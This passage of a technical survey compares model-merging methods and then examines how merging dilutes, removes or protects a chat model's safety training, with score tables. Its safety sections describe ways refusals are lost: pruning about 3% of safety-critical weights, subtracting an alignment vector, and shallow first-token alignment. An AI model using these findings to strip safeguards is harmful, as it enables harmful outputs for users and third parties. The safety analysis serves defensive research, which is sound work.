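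Deleting such changes helped in most of the tests. On eight question-answering tasks with T5-large, the consensus mask raised task arithmetic from 63.8 to 68.6 and TIES from 62.8 to 69.1, while the specialists scored 80.7. The mask also raised task arithmetic from 71.9 to 73.5 on the seven tasks above, and from 74.0 to 78.9 on 20 image tasks with the larger CLIP model. But it slightly lowered TIES scores with the smaller CLIP model, where removing only the "catastrophic" weights worked better. *Post-Hoc Merging is Not Enough* (2026) later reused the two-part rule, which makes a mask for each task and then requires a minimum number of tasks to agree.

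He, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Localize-and-Stitch*, learn the masks from labeled examples instead of computing them from the sizes of the changes. For each specialist, they look for a small set of changes that works well when added to the base model on its own:

$$\min_{m\in[0,1]^d}\;\ell_i(\theta_0+m\odot\tau_i)+\beta\sum_j m^{(j)}$$

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on task i and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The second term pushes entries of the mask toward zero, and β controls how strongly. After training, He and colleagues round each entry to 0 or 1. About 1% of the weights were enough to recover over 99% of a specialist's performance, with 64 labeled examples per class or task. Where several masks include the same weight, the merge averages those specialists' changes to it. The merge needs no coefficient.

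If labeled examples aren't available, a "dataless" version keeps the largest 5% of each task vector, which is close to TIES without the sign election. The table shows He and colleagues' average scores for specialists fine-tuned from RoBERTa on twelve language tasks and from CLIP on eight image tasks. Every merging method except plain averaging and the dataless version used held-out or test data.

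| | Twelve language tasks | Eight image tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 81.1 | 90.5 |
| Plain average | 56.3 | 65.8 |
| Task arithmetic | 67.5 | 70.1 |
| TIES | 62.1 | 73.6 |
| Fisher merging | 69.0 | 68.3 |
| RegMean | 73.9 | 71.8 |
| AdaMerging | 63.7 | 80.1 |
| Consensus task arithmetic | 71.5 | 73.7 |
| Localize-and-Stitch, dataless | 73.4 | 74.0 |
| Localize-and-Stitch | 75.9 | 79.9 |

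The rankings for language and images differ a lot. AdaMerging was the best method on images, but both it and TIES scored below ordinary task arithmetic on language. RegMean, from 2022, came second on language. A method's success with CLIP is therefore weak evidence that it will work on language models, even small ones that only classify text.

He and colleagues also merged three downloaded versions of GPT-2 XL, tuned for general reasoning, science and truthfulness. Localize-and-Stitch averaged 36.7 over three benchmarks, compared with 34.4 for plain averaging and 41.1 for the specialists. Nearly all of the gain over plain averaging came from the science benchmark. On MMLU, a knowledge test with four options per question, every merged model scored between 23% and 26%, about what guessing would give.

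Localize-and-Stitch attributes the success of small masks to reduced overlap. Most pairs of language tasks shared less than 5% of the weights in their combined masks. But the experiment by Wang and colleagues had no overlap and lost as much as an ordinary merge. The total amount of change may explain the difference. In that experiment, seven eighths of the weights carried changes from other specialists, while in the eight-task Localize-and-Stitch merge, only about 7% of the weights changed. Smaller masks reduce both overlap and total change, so the results don't show which matters more.

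### EMR-Merging

Consensus task arithmetic and Localize-and-Stitch each produce one ordinary model. *EMR-Merging* gives up that goal. Its name stands for "elect, mask and rescale". It first builds one shared vector, τ_uni, by adding up the task vectors to choose a sign for each weight, as TIES does, and then taking the largest change with that sign. Each task then gets its own mask and a single rescaling number:

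$$M_i^{(j)}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \tau_i^{(j)}\tau_{\text{uni}}^{(j)}>0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}
\qquad
r_i=\frac{\sum_j|\tau_i^{(j)}|}{\sum_j|M_i^{(j)}\tau_{\text{uni}}^{(j)}|}$$

For an input from task i, the model uses the weights θ₀ + rᵢ(Mᵢ ⊙ τ_uni). The mask Mᵢ removes every change in τ_uni whose sign disagrees with the specialist's, and the factor rᵢ restores the average size of the specialist's changes.

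In the toy example, the shared vector is (9, 6, 6, 0). B had lowered the second weight by 8, so B's mask removes the shared increase of 6 and returns the weight to its base value, whereas TIES had left it above that value. The mask cannot restore B's own change, because the shared vector can hold only one sign for each weight.

EMR-Merging can choose a mask only if the input's task is known. A program that handles only sentiment questions can always use the sentiment mask, but a general chat assistant gets unlabeled requests that may mix several skills. The method therefore yields a compact set of approximate specialists, not one merged model. Each extra mask takes one bit per weight, or 1/32 of the storage of a model with 32-bit weights.

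EMR-Merging averaged 80.2 on the eight GLUE tasks where DARE had failed, compared with 85.6 for the specialists and 70.0 for RegMean, the best of the ordinary merges. On seven text classification tasks with GPT-2, it scored 80.4, compared with 82.0 for the specialists and 70.0 for task arithmetic. Its advantage over ordinary merges almost disappeared on the eleven T0-3B tasks from the TIES experiments, where it scored 67.1 and tuned TIES scored 66.4.

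Most of the gain depends on knowing the task. On eight image tasks, the shared vector alone scored 59.3%, which is worse than a plain average. Adding the masks raised this to 86.8%, and rescaling brought it to 88.7%. A single merged model is at a disadvantage when compared with that last figure, because it has to use the same weights for every input.

### Clashes between whole directions

TIES, DARE and the masks all decide what to do with each weight separately. But a linear layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix, so each output depends on many weights together. Two specialists can clash in those outputs without changing a single weight in common. Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs, and two specialists, P and Q, whose changes to it are

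$$\Delta_P=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad
\Delta_Q=\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\-1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad
\Delta_P+\Delta_Q=\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

The two matrices have no sign conflicts and, written as lists of numbers, are exactly orthogonal. Yet for the input (1, 1), P adds (2, 2) to the output and Q adds (−1, −1), so the merged layer adds only (1, 1), half of what P adds alone. For the input (1, −1), P adds (2, −2) and Q adds (1, −1), so the merged layer adds (3, −3), which is more than either adds alone. This is one way the specialists in Wang and colleagues' experiment could have harmed each other.

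The singular value decomposition, or SVD, brings out such clashes. It writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

$$\Delta=\sum_r\sigma_r\,u_r v_r^{\top}=U\Sigma V^{\top}$$

Each piece responds to one input direction, v_r, and produces output in one direction, u_r. The singular value σ_r, which is never negative, gives the strength. The input directions are at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions. For the merged matrix above,

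$$\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix}
=3\cdot\frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}
+1\cdot\frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The first piece triples inputs along (1, −1) and maps inputs along (1, 1) to zero. The second leaves inputs along (1, 1) unchanged and maps inputs along (1, −1) to zero. P's update has a strength of 2 in both directions. Q's has a strength of 1 in both but reverses inputs along (1, 1). Adding the two updates therefore gives a strength of 2 + 1 = 3 along (1, −1) and 2 − 1 = 1 along (1, 1).

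Task Singular Vectors, which Gargiulo and colleagues proposed in 2024, is meant to prevent this by giving each specialist its own directions. It decomposes each specialist's change to a layer into pieces and, when merging N specialists, keeps roughly the strongest 1/N of the pieces from each. *Model Merging* reports that this retains 99% of accuracy, because layer changes are close to low rank, meaning that a few strong pieces account for most of each change. Keeping only 1/N also leaves enough directions for every specialist, since a space with d dimensions has only d directions at right angles to one another.

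The next step puts the remaining output directions of all the specialists side by side in one matrix, Û, and the input directions in another, V̂. Directions from one specialist are at right angles, but those from different specialists may overlap. To separate them, the method decomposes Û itself and drops its singular values:

$$\hat U=R\,D\,S^{\top}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad U_\perp=R\,S^{\top}$$

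It treats V̂ in the same way and rebuilds the merged change as

$$\Delta_{\text{TSV}}=U_\perp\hat\Sigma V_\perp^{\top}$$

where Σ̂ contains the strengths of the pieces that it kept. U⊥ is the closest matrix to Û whose columns are at right angles. If two specialists' directions were 60 degrees apart, for instance, each would turn by 15 degrees so that they ended up 90 degrees apart.

*Model Merging* tests the method on merges of 8, 14 and 20 specialists of the smaller CLIP model. In each case the method reduced a measure of overlap between singular vectors and significantly improved accuracy. Combining selection and separation of the pieces also helped more than the two separate gains would suggest. These results are for image tasks only. Separation also distorts each specialist by moving its directions away from the ones it learned. *Robust and Efficient Continual Model Merging via Global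 Singular Subspace Separation* (2026) finds that these distortions build up when models are added one at a time and separated again at every step. It stores what each separation removed, so that the next merge can start from the original directions.

Iso-C, from *No Task Left Behind*, keeps the directions of the summed update and changes their strengths. It adds up the specialists' changes to a layer, decomposes the sum, and replaces all r singular values with their mean:

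$$\sum_i\Delta_i=U\Sigma V^{\top}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad
\Delta_{\text{Iso-C}}=\bar\sigma\,UV^{\top},\qquad \bar\sigma=\frac1r\sum_{k=1}^{r}\sigma_k$$

A merge coefficient, chosen on held-out data, then scales the result. Iso-C equalizes the strengths because a sum exaggerates directions that several specialists share and leaves the others too weak. In the example with P and Q, it changes the strengths from 3 and 1 to 2 and 2. The result happens to equal P's update, so Q's contribution is lost. Equal strengths are therefore not always right, although a real layer has hundreds or thousands of directions and so more room for both specialists.

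To support Iso-C, *No Task Left Behind* first tested whether near-orthogonal task vectors explain low interference, as Ilharco and colleagues had proposed. Across eight image tasks, the cosine between a specialist's task vector and the merged one had no clear relation to the share of the specialist's gain that survived task arithmetic. The paper then measured how much of a specialist's update lies within the strongest output directions of the merged update. This share ranged from 0.75 to 0.87 and correlated strongly with the surviving gain (0.88), though across only eight tasks.

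The merged model did best on tasks that resembled others in the merge, such as the two digit recognition tasks and the two satellite image tasks. It did worse on textures, car models and scenes, which had less in common with the rest. Shared directions therefore helped some specialists, although Task Singular Vectors treats overlap as interference. Both views can be right, because specialists that share a direction may push the output the same way or opposite ways. Flattening the strengths of the directions improved both the alignment and the accuracy of the merged image models. With many different tasks, some directions are too weak to appear in the sum, so an extended version, Iso-CTS, replaces the weakest shared directions with directions from individual specialists.

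WUDI-Merging, from *Whoever Started the Interference Should End It* (2025), shares RegMean's aim of matching each specialist's outputs on its own inputs. RegMean needs statistics from the data, but WUDI-Merging estimates the relevant input directions from the task vectors. When gradient descent trains a linear layer, each example changes the weights by a multiple of that example's input. The accumulated change τᵢ is therefore a combination of the inputs that the layer saw in training, and can stand in for them. The method chooses the merged change τ for each layer by minimizing

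$$\sum_i\frac{1}{\lVert\tau_i\rVert^2}\,\big\lVert\tau_i^{\top}(\tau-\tau_i)\big\rVert^2$$

*Whoever Started the Interference Should End It* defines the interference vector as τ − τᵢ, which is everything in the merge that didn't come from specialist i. The objective allows this difference to be large as long as it has little effect on specialist i's inputs. The merge needs no data or merge coefficient.

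The substitution works only if a layer's inputs stay roughly the same during fine-tuning, because otherwise τᵢ mixes old inputs with new ones. *Whoever Started the Interference Should End It* supports this assumption with measurements on the smaller CLIP model, which showed consistent inputs between the base model and the specialists. A language model that has undergone long further training, such as Code Llama, would be a much harder test.

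## First tests of whether safety training survives merging (2024 to 2025)

The merges described so far combined skills such as mathematics and programming. Merging can also weaken a chat model's safety training, which teaches it to refuse harmful requests. How this happens depends on which of the models involved received the safety training.

If the base model already refused harmful requests, every specialist inherits the refusals, and the merged model loses them only if the added task vectors undo them. But if the safety training comes from only one specialist, averaging weakens refusal as it would any other specialist's skill.

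A toy calculation shows how differently the two cases behave. Suppose a single number measures a model's tendency to refuse a harmful request, changes to that number add up, and the model refuses whenever it is above 0.5. In the first case, the base model scores 1.0, and four skill specialists each lower the number by 0.2. In the second, the base model scores 0, one safety specialist raises the number by 1.0, and three skill specialists do not change it.

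| | Plain average (λ = 0.25) | λ = 0.6 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety in the base model | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| Safety in one specialist | 0.25 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

In the first case, all four specialists and their average still refuse, but adding their changes together in full produces a model that complies. In the second case, the average complies even though none of the skill specialists' changes counteracted the safety training. Raising the merge coefficient weakens safety when the safety training is in the base model, but strengthens it when the training is in one specialist. Refusal in real models doesn't depend on a single number, but a model mostly either answers or refuses, so gradual dilution of its safety training can look like a sudden loss.

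A chat model such as Llama-3-8B-Instruct is the base model when someone fine-tunes it further, but a specialist when someone merges it with other descendants of the pretrained Llama-3-8B. Safety is one of MergeBench's five specialist domains. In tests from 2026, the effect of a merge on safety depended on the base model.

### Merges with an unsafe source

In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch*, Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024) tested several popular merging methods. They found that the merged models took on the unsafe behavior of a poorly aligned source model along with its expertise.

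Some merging methods fit their coefficients to example data. If those examples cover only mathematics, say, nothing in the fit rewards keeping the safer model's changes. Hammoud and colleagues therefore treated safety as one more skill to optimize. They generated synthetic safety examples as well as examples from each domain, and fitted the merge to both. The merged models did well on safety and on the domains. This remedy doesn't apply to methods that use no data, such as a plain average.

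Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LED-Merging*, tested the same kind of merge in more detail before proposing a new method. They combined Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a mathematics model and a coding model. All three descended from the pretrained Llama-3-8B, so only the instruct model carried much safety training. The table shows how often each model complied with harmful requests from HarmBench, so lower is better. Model Stock is a variant of averaging that sets the averaging weights layer by layer.

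| | HarmBench, with math model | GSM8K | HarmBench, with code model | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct model alone | 21.50 | 81.05 | 21.50 | 1.00 |
| Math or code model alone | 42.00 | 79.00 | 61.25 | 33.60 |
| Task arithmetic | 26.50 | 54.59 | 38.00 | 37.80 |
| TIES | 35.75 | 55.37 | 45.00 | 41.60 |
| Model Stock | 36.00 | 59.67 | 17.25 | 47.00 |
| LED-Merging | 21.00 | 49.89 | 14.75 | 47.20 |

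Task arithmetic and TIES ended up between the two sources each time, within about five points of the midpoint. That is roughly what dilution would produce. But mathematics suffered more than safety did. Both sources solved about 80% of the GSM8K problems, and every merge solved fewer than 60%. (The instruct model's 1.00 on MBPP probably reflects the format of its answers rather than an inability to program, so the merges' apparent gains over the coding model deserve some suspicion.)

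*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) tested dilution alone by gradually blending two instruct models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B, back toward their own pretrained versions. Scores on ToxiGen, a test of toxic output, fell as the pretrained model's share grew, then settled near the pretrained models' level of roughly 43% to 60%. Scores on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, hardly changed. The pretrained models presumably had that knowledge already, so blending could dilute only the safety training, and the results don't show that safety is more fragile than knowledge.

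The paper also argues that any such blend is at least as safe as the pretrained model, which anyone can already download. Merging doesn't guarantee this, because a merged model can be less safe than both of its sources. Ma and colleagues merged Mistral-7B-Instruct, which complied with 54.75% of harmful requests, with a mathematics model that complied with 46.00%. The merged model complied with 55.75% when they used task arithmetic and 62.00% when they used TIES. There was little safety to preserve in this case, since the supposedly safe model already complied with more than half of the requests.

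A broken merge can also have a low harmful-compliance rate, because a model that can't follow instructions can't follow harmful ones either. A low rate is therefore evidence of safety only if other evidence shows that the model still works. Some Llama-2-13B merges made with Model Stock repeated the prompt template or produced confused text, so Ma and colleagues left out those merges' safety scores.

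### Merging compared with mixing data

In *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) used a different comparison and reached a more favorable conclusion about merging. Their base model, an earlier checkpoint of Cohere's multilingual Aya 23 8B, had no special safety training. They fine-tuned one copy on general instructions and another on harmful requests paired with safe answers, then merged the two. They compared the merged model with a single model trained on a mixture with 15% safety data.

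They ran the comparison first with ordinary fine-tuning and then with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. GPT-4 judged the outputs in six languages. In the table, "harm" is the percentage reduction in harmful outputs from the base model, and "wins" is how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to the base model's on general requests. Higher is better for both. SLERP interpolates between two models along an arc instead of along a straight line.

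| | Harm, fine-tuning | Wins, fine-tuning | Harm, DPO | Wins, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General specialist | 41.4 | 70.0 | 39.2 | 70.7 |
| Safety specialist | 64.4 | 64.8 | 68.2 | 75.0 |
| 15% safety mixture | 56.6 | 67.4 | 54.7 | 71.0 |
| Weighted average | 49.1 | 76.0 | 48.6 | 75.0 |
| SLERP | 58.2 | 72.6 | 57.8 | 78.0 |
| TIES | 45.2 | 74.9 | 65.1 | 63.6 |
| DARE with TIES | 56.1 | 70.0 | 55.9 | 78.5 |

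The merges beat the mixture in seven of eight comparisons on general requests, but in only four of eight on safety. Only SLERP won all of its comparisons. The largest safety gain, 10.4 points for TIES after DPO, came with a loss of 7.4 points on general requests. The merges had an advantage because Aakanksha and colleagues searched for the best contribution from each model, while the mixture stayed at 15%.

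All eight merges were safer than the general specialist and less safe than the safety specialist. On a scale where the general specialist scores 0% and the safety specialist 100%, the weighted average scored about a third after both ordinary fine-tuning and DPO, while SLERP scored 73% after ordinary fine-tuning and 64% after DPO. TIES scored 17% and 89%, which makes it hard to recommend for or against. The paper's conclusion that merging helps safety is compatible with dilution, because merging improved safety relative to the mixture but lost some of the safety specialist's gain.

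Results for individual languages look less orderly. In English, after DPO, the two specialists reduced harmful outputs by 59.1% and 76.4%, but their weighted average reduced them by only 33.4%. In Arabic, TIES reduced them by 69.4%, more than either specialist (36.5% and 61.3%). Dilution can't explain these two results, because both fall outside the range of the specialists being merged.

Giving the safety specialist more weight made the averaged model safer but worse at general requests. Aakanksha and colleagues report that a weight of 0.3 was already enough to beat the mixture on safety, which is hard to reconcile with the weighted averages in the table. When they applied DPO after merging instead of before, harm fell by 61.2% instead of 57.8%, but the win rate dropped from 78.0% to 74.0%.

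In another experiment, they trained six specialists, one per language, each with a 15% share of safety data. A TIES merge of all six produced up to 6.6% less harm than one model trained on all the languages together, and did up to 3.8% better on general requests. Every specialist had learned to refuse, so the merge didn't depend on a single safety vector that the others could dilute.

### Are refusals more fragile than skills?

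Two hypotheses from 2024 suggest that refusals might be easier to lose than other abilities. One is that refusals depend on very few weights. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) searched for such weights in Llama-2-chat. They scored each weight's importance for refusing harmful requests and, separately, for following ordinary instructions. They then selected the weights that ranked high for safety but not for ordinary use.

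The remaining weights made up about 3% of the model. Setting them to zero raised the harmful-compliance rate from 0 to over 90%, while average accuracy on six ordinary tasks stayed mostly intact. A merge that disturbed the same 3% might therefore destroy refusals without a noticeable loss of accuracy on ordinary tasks.

But merging shifts weights by small amounts rather than setting them to zero. It is also unclear whether safety is unusual in being concentrated in few weights, since Localize-and-Stitch recovered over 99% of a specialist's performance on tasks unrelated to safety from about 1% of its weight changes. Wei and colleagues also found that freezing the safety-critical weights protected a model only against minor fine-tuning. Further training could apparently bypass the old refusal mechanism without changing it, and a task vector could presumably do the same.

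The other hypothesis concerns the first words of a reply. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens. A model that begins with "I can't help" will go on to refuse, but little in its training makes it switch to a refusal after it begins with "Sure". If so, a merge could turn a refusal into a full answer just by changing the opening words.

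Later work suggests that this weakness comes from how developers train models and isn't inevitable. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that training in stages suppressed the tokens of unsafe replies about three times as strongly in total as standard DPO. Even between positions 20 and 100, well past the opening, average suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that models' internal states still carry a signal of harm deep into a reply, which becomes clear when one inserts the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn. A model that has started to comply may therefore still contain the information it would need to stop.

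None of this work measured merged models. The nearest evidence comes from fine-tuning, where adding a single task vector to a safe base model can weaken its refusals. In *SafeMERGE*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, which contains nothing harmful. The model then complied with 28.3% of the harmful requests in the DirectHarm test, up from 11.3%. Its score on the knowledge test MMLU fell only slightly, from 63.1 to 62.8, as did its instruction-following score, from 78.3 to 78.1.

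So refusals were more fragile than general abilities there. The opposite happened in Ma and colleagues' merge of the instruct and mathematics models, where task arithmetic lowered the GSM8K score by about 25 points but raised the instruct model's harmful-compliance rate by only five. The evidence doesn't support a general rule that safety degrades first. A direct test of the second hypothesis would have to compare the probabilities of refusing and complying openings before and after a merge.

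### Methods that protect safety

The simplest proposal is to add the safety training back at full strength. Thakkar and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, start from a pretrained model θ₀, a domain expert θ_d and a general chat model θ_a, and compute

$$\hat\theta=\theta_0+(\theta_d-\theta_0)+(\theta_a-\theta_0)$$

MergeAlign is task arithmetic with two vectors and a coefficient of 1. It was applied to medical and financial versions of Llama-3-8B, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the safe model. Each domain score is the average of five benchmarks, and the safety score is the percentage of safe replies to 659 prompts that people wrote to provoke harmful answers.

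| | Medicine | Safety | Finance | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 51.6 | 22.6 | 68.9 | 22.6 |
| Domain expert | 61.4 | 29.7 | 74.5 | 53.0 |
| Chat model | 58.1 | 98.8 | 70.8 | 98.8 |
| SLERP | 62.2 | 92.3 | 73.2 | 92.4 |
| MergeAlign | 61.3 | 98.3 | 74.1 | 97.9 |

MergeAlign kept nearly all of the safety and lowered average domain performance by less than half a point. Scores on some individual tests changed more. On one financial question-answering test the score fell from 74.4 to 67.6, while on a test of sentiment in financial text it rose from 65.6 to 74.3.

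The success fits the second row of the toy table, where safety comes from one specialist and a coefficient of 1 preserves it. Thakkar and colleagues tried smaller coefficients and got worse results. They also gave the medical expert its own safety training, using 7,000 examples, but only 45.8% of its replies were safe. However, this compares a small training run with Meta's much larger one, which the merge benefits from without repeating.

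The method had mixed results on Qwen-2.5 models. It made a coding expert safer with little loss of performance, but a mathematics expert lost both safety and mathematical skill. Thakkar and colleagues suspect that mathematical reasoning is especially sensitive to changes in the weights. Dropping half of the changes with DARE helped somewhat but didn't solve the problem. Song and Zheng point out that the arithmetic also works in reverse, so subtracting the alignment vector from a safe model can recover an unsafe one.

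LED-Merging is more selective. Its name stands for "location, election and disjoint". To locate important weights, it uses example questions and answers for each task and scores every weight by

$$I(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_x\,\big|\theta\odot\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(x)\big|$$

which estimates how much the loss ℒ would change if that weight were zero. It does this in both the base model and the specialist, and elects only the weights that rank near the top in both. The disjoint step then discards any weight that two or more tasks elected. Discarded weights, like those that no task elected, return to their base values. Consensus task arithmetic follows nearly the opposite rule, since it keeps changes only where at least two tasks need them.

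Ma and colleagues justify the disjoint step by showing that the top fifth of weights for safety overlaps substantially with the top fifth for mathematics or code, especially in the attention layers. Some of this overlap comes from the measure, which multiplies each weight by its gradient, so large weights tend to rank high for every task.

Removing the shared weights made an enormous difference to the Mistral merge:

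| | HarmBench | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct model | 54.75 | 50.19 | 9.74 |
| Mathematics model | 46.00 | 75.36 | 27.32 |
| LED-Merging without the disjoint step | 63.00 | 72.93 | 23.18 |
| LED-Merging | 16.00 | 50.34 | 14.20 |

The full method cut the harmful-compliance rate to about a third of the better source model's, but the merged model solved no more GSM8K problems than the instruct model. On MATH, it kept about a quarter of the mathematics model's lead. The abstract of *LED-Merging* reports that 95% of utility was preserved, but by the paper's own calculation, a three-way Llama merge kept 66.3% of the mathematics specialist's GSM8K score.

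It's also unclear why the merged model is so much safer than both of its source models. Ma and colleagues attribute this to better selection of safety weights. But the merged model may refuse more requests of all kinds, and none of their benchmarks measures how often a model refuses harmless ones.

SafeMERGE repairs a single specialist model when fine-tuning has weakened the safety of its base model, and doesn't combine several skills. Djuhera and colleagues train a second LoRA adapter on up to 2,500 harmful requests paired with safe answers, then blend it into the specialist's adapter only in layers that seem to have lost safety.

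To find those layers, they subtract the pretrained weights from the chat model's weights, which gives a matrix V for each layer, and treat V as the direction of safety training. For the specialist's change ΔW_f they compute

$$C=\frac{VV^\top}{\lVert V\rVert_F},\qquad \rho=\cos\big(\Delta W_f,\;C\,\Delta W_f\big)$$

where ‖V‖_F is the overall size of V. If ρ is low, the specialist's change points away from the directions that safety training used. Below a threshold of about 0.7, the layer gets a weighted average of the two adapters, with 70% or 80% from the specialist in the settings that worked best. With Llama-3.1 this affected 29 of 64 adapter layers. The next table shows GSM8K accuracy followed by the harmful-compliance rate on DirectHarm.

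| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 22.7 / 5.0 | 27.4 / 27.8 | 27.0 / 7.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 73.8 / 11.3 | 78.2 / 28.3 | 78.5 / 8.8 |
| Qwen-2-7B-Instruct | 58.4 / 18.2 | 70.1 / 25.3 | 72.9 / 8.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 54.6 / 14.2 | 77.0 / 22.1 | 78.4 / 10.1 |

SafeMERGE lost almost no skill and left three of the four models safer than before fine-tuning, because its second adapter adds new safety training. Other repairs lost more skill. Merging the fine-tuned Qwen-2.5 model with its own instruct model reduced its GSM8K score to 65.7 and left the harmful-compliance rate at 17.7%. Mixing safety examples into the original fine-tuning data came closer to SafeMERGE's results, with a score of 77.8 and a rate of 12.5%, but it can't repair a model that has already been fine-tuned.

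Djuhera and colleagues tuned the threshold on the test questions, as earlier work had done. To see whether this affected the results for Llama-3.1, they tuned on a fifth of the data and tested on the rest, and got the same threshold and similar scores. They tested only direct harmful requests, not jailbreaks, which disguise a request to avoid a refusal.

Among the other methods tested for blending the two adapters, DARE did about as well as the weighted average. TIES worked for Llama-2 on GSM8K but mostly pushed the models back toward their state before fine-tuning. The Qwen-2.5 model merged with TIES scored 56.7 on GSM8K, barely above the original model's 54.6, and its harmful-compliance rate was 15.5%, slightly worse than the original's 14.2%.

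## Comparing the methods on recent language models (late 2024 to early 2026)

Most of the scores so far come from papers that introduced a method, and the new method usually did best. Starting in late 2024, several research groups published broader comparisons on larger models and harder tasks.

The first was *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?*, whose lead author also led the work on TIES. It tested the plain average, task arithmetic, TIES and DARE on Google's PaLM-2 models, with 1 to 64 billion weights, and merged up to eight fully fine-tuned specialists. Merging worked better when the models were larger and when the base model already did well on new tasks. Larger models also allowed more specialists to be merged. Merges of eight large specialists often beat a jointly trained model on unfamiliar tasks. At the largest sizes, the four methods performed very similarly.

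He et al. object that the models and evaluation code are closed, and that tasks such as sentiment analysis and paraphrase detection require little reasoning. The finding about strong base models also needs careful interpretation when the measure is retention, because a stronger base model can raise retention by itself.

### MergeBench

MergeBench (He et al.) compares eight merging methods, one of them in two versions, on open models. The base models are the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of two Llama and two Gemma models. Five specialists were fine-tuned from each, for mathematics, code, instruction following, multilingual understanding and safety, and each method was used to merge each set of five. The table shows average retention over the five skills, in percent, for some of the methods.

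| Base model | Plain average | Task arithmetic | TIES | RegMean | Localize-and-Stitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 66.4 | 70.3 | 61.7 | 76.8 | 76.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B, instruct | 89.9 | 89.9 | 87.0 | 91.6 | 90.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 57.0 | 72.9 | 63.0 | 80.7 | 74.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, instruct | 94.4 | 93.9 | 98.6 | 97.6 | 96.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 89.4 | 91.1 | 92.1 | 89.3 | 92.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instruct | 98.3 | 104.6 | 101.1 | 88.2 | 100.1 |
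| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.1 | 84.8 | 81.4 | 80.6 | 91.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruct | 88.6 | 90.0 | 93.7 | 90.4 | 95.1 |
| All eight | 83.1 | 87.2 | 84.8 | 86.9 | 89.7 |

Localize-and-Stitch came first overall, and its dataless version came second with 89.1%. Four of MergeBench's six authors had also developed that method, so the result is not entirely independent. Consensus task arithmetic scored 87.6%, DARE 83.1% and Fisher merging 83.0%. Task arithmetic differs from the plain average only in its tuned coefficient, which added about four points. TIES also has a tuned coefficient but gained less than two points.

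The base model mattered more than the merging method. Instruction-tuned bases gave much higher retention than pretrained ones, and He and colleagues suggest this is because specialists fine-tuned from an instruction-tuned base share more of their training and so end up closer together.

He and colleagues also conclude that all methods do better on larger models, but their results don't fully support this. With the instruction-tuned Llama models, every method retained less at 8B than at 3B. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the 8B and 9B models trained at a learning rate five times higher and their mathematics specialists went through an extra stage of reinforcement learning. The higher learning rate may explain why the larger models forgot more. On unrelated tests, task arithmetic kept 91% of the base model's performance for Gemma-2-2B and 75% for Gemma-2-9B,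 and 88% and 69% for the pretrained Llama models at 3B and 8B.

Tuning was harder than in the older experiments because most of the benchmarks have no separate validation questions. He et al. tuned on substitute tasks instead. For multilingual skill, for example, they used LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. They tried ten settings for task arithmetic, 30 each for TIES and DARE, and 35 for consensus task arithmetic. A poor substitute task can lead to poor settings in any of these searches, and the larger searches also took much longer. TIES and DARE took the longest of all the methods.

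### Safety compared with the other skills

MergeBench's safety score, where higher is better, averages four tests. Three measure how often the model refuses harmful requests, and the fourth, XSTest, also includes harmless requests that sound harmful.

He et al. report retention only as an average over the five skills, so we can't tell exactly how much of the safety specialist's skill survived. But they give each merged model's score on each skill, which shows how much the choice of method matters. The last column of this table shows the lowest score divided by the highest among the nine merges of each base model, averaged over the eight base models. A low figure means a badly chosen method can lose much of the skill.

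| Skill | Mean merged score, pretrained bases | Mean merged score, instruct bases | Lowest merge as a share of the highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 22.1 | 51.3 | 57% |
| Mathematics | 43.8 | 55.6 | 71% |
| Safety | 59.8 | 80.7 | 75% |
| Code | 43.0 | 52.4 | 86% |
| Multilingual | 51.1 | 51.7 | 90% |

By this measure, the choice of merging method affected safety more than it affected code and multilingual skill, about as much as mathematics, and less than instruction following, so safety doesn't look uniquely fragile.

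Multilingual skill may look robust to merging because fine-tuning had added little that could be lost. The multilingual specialists trained on about 6,000 examples, compared with about 348,000 for safety, and their tests are translations of general knowledge and reasoning benchmarks that the base models could already handle. The instruction-following specialists trained on 30,000 examples, so fine-tuning may have changed them much less than the safety and mathematics specialists.

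Safety and instruction following also depended most on the base model. Together they account for about 70% of the gap in merged scores between pretrained and instruction-tuned bases. Some of that gap existed before merging. The published retention figures imply that the specialists averaged about 56 on pretrained bases and 62 on instruction-tuned ones. The merged models averaged 44 and 58, so more than half of the 14-point gap arose in the merge.

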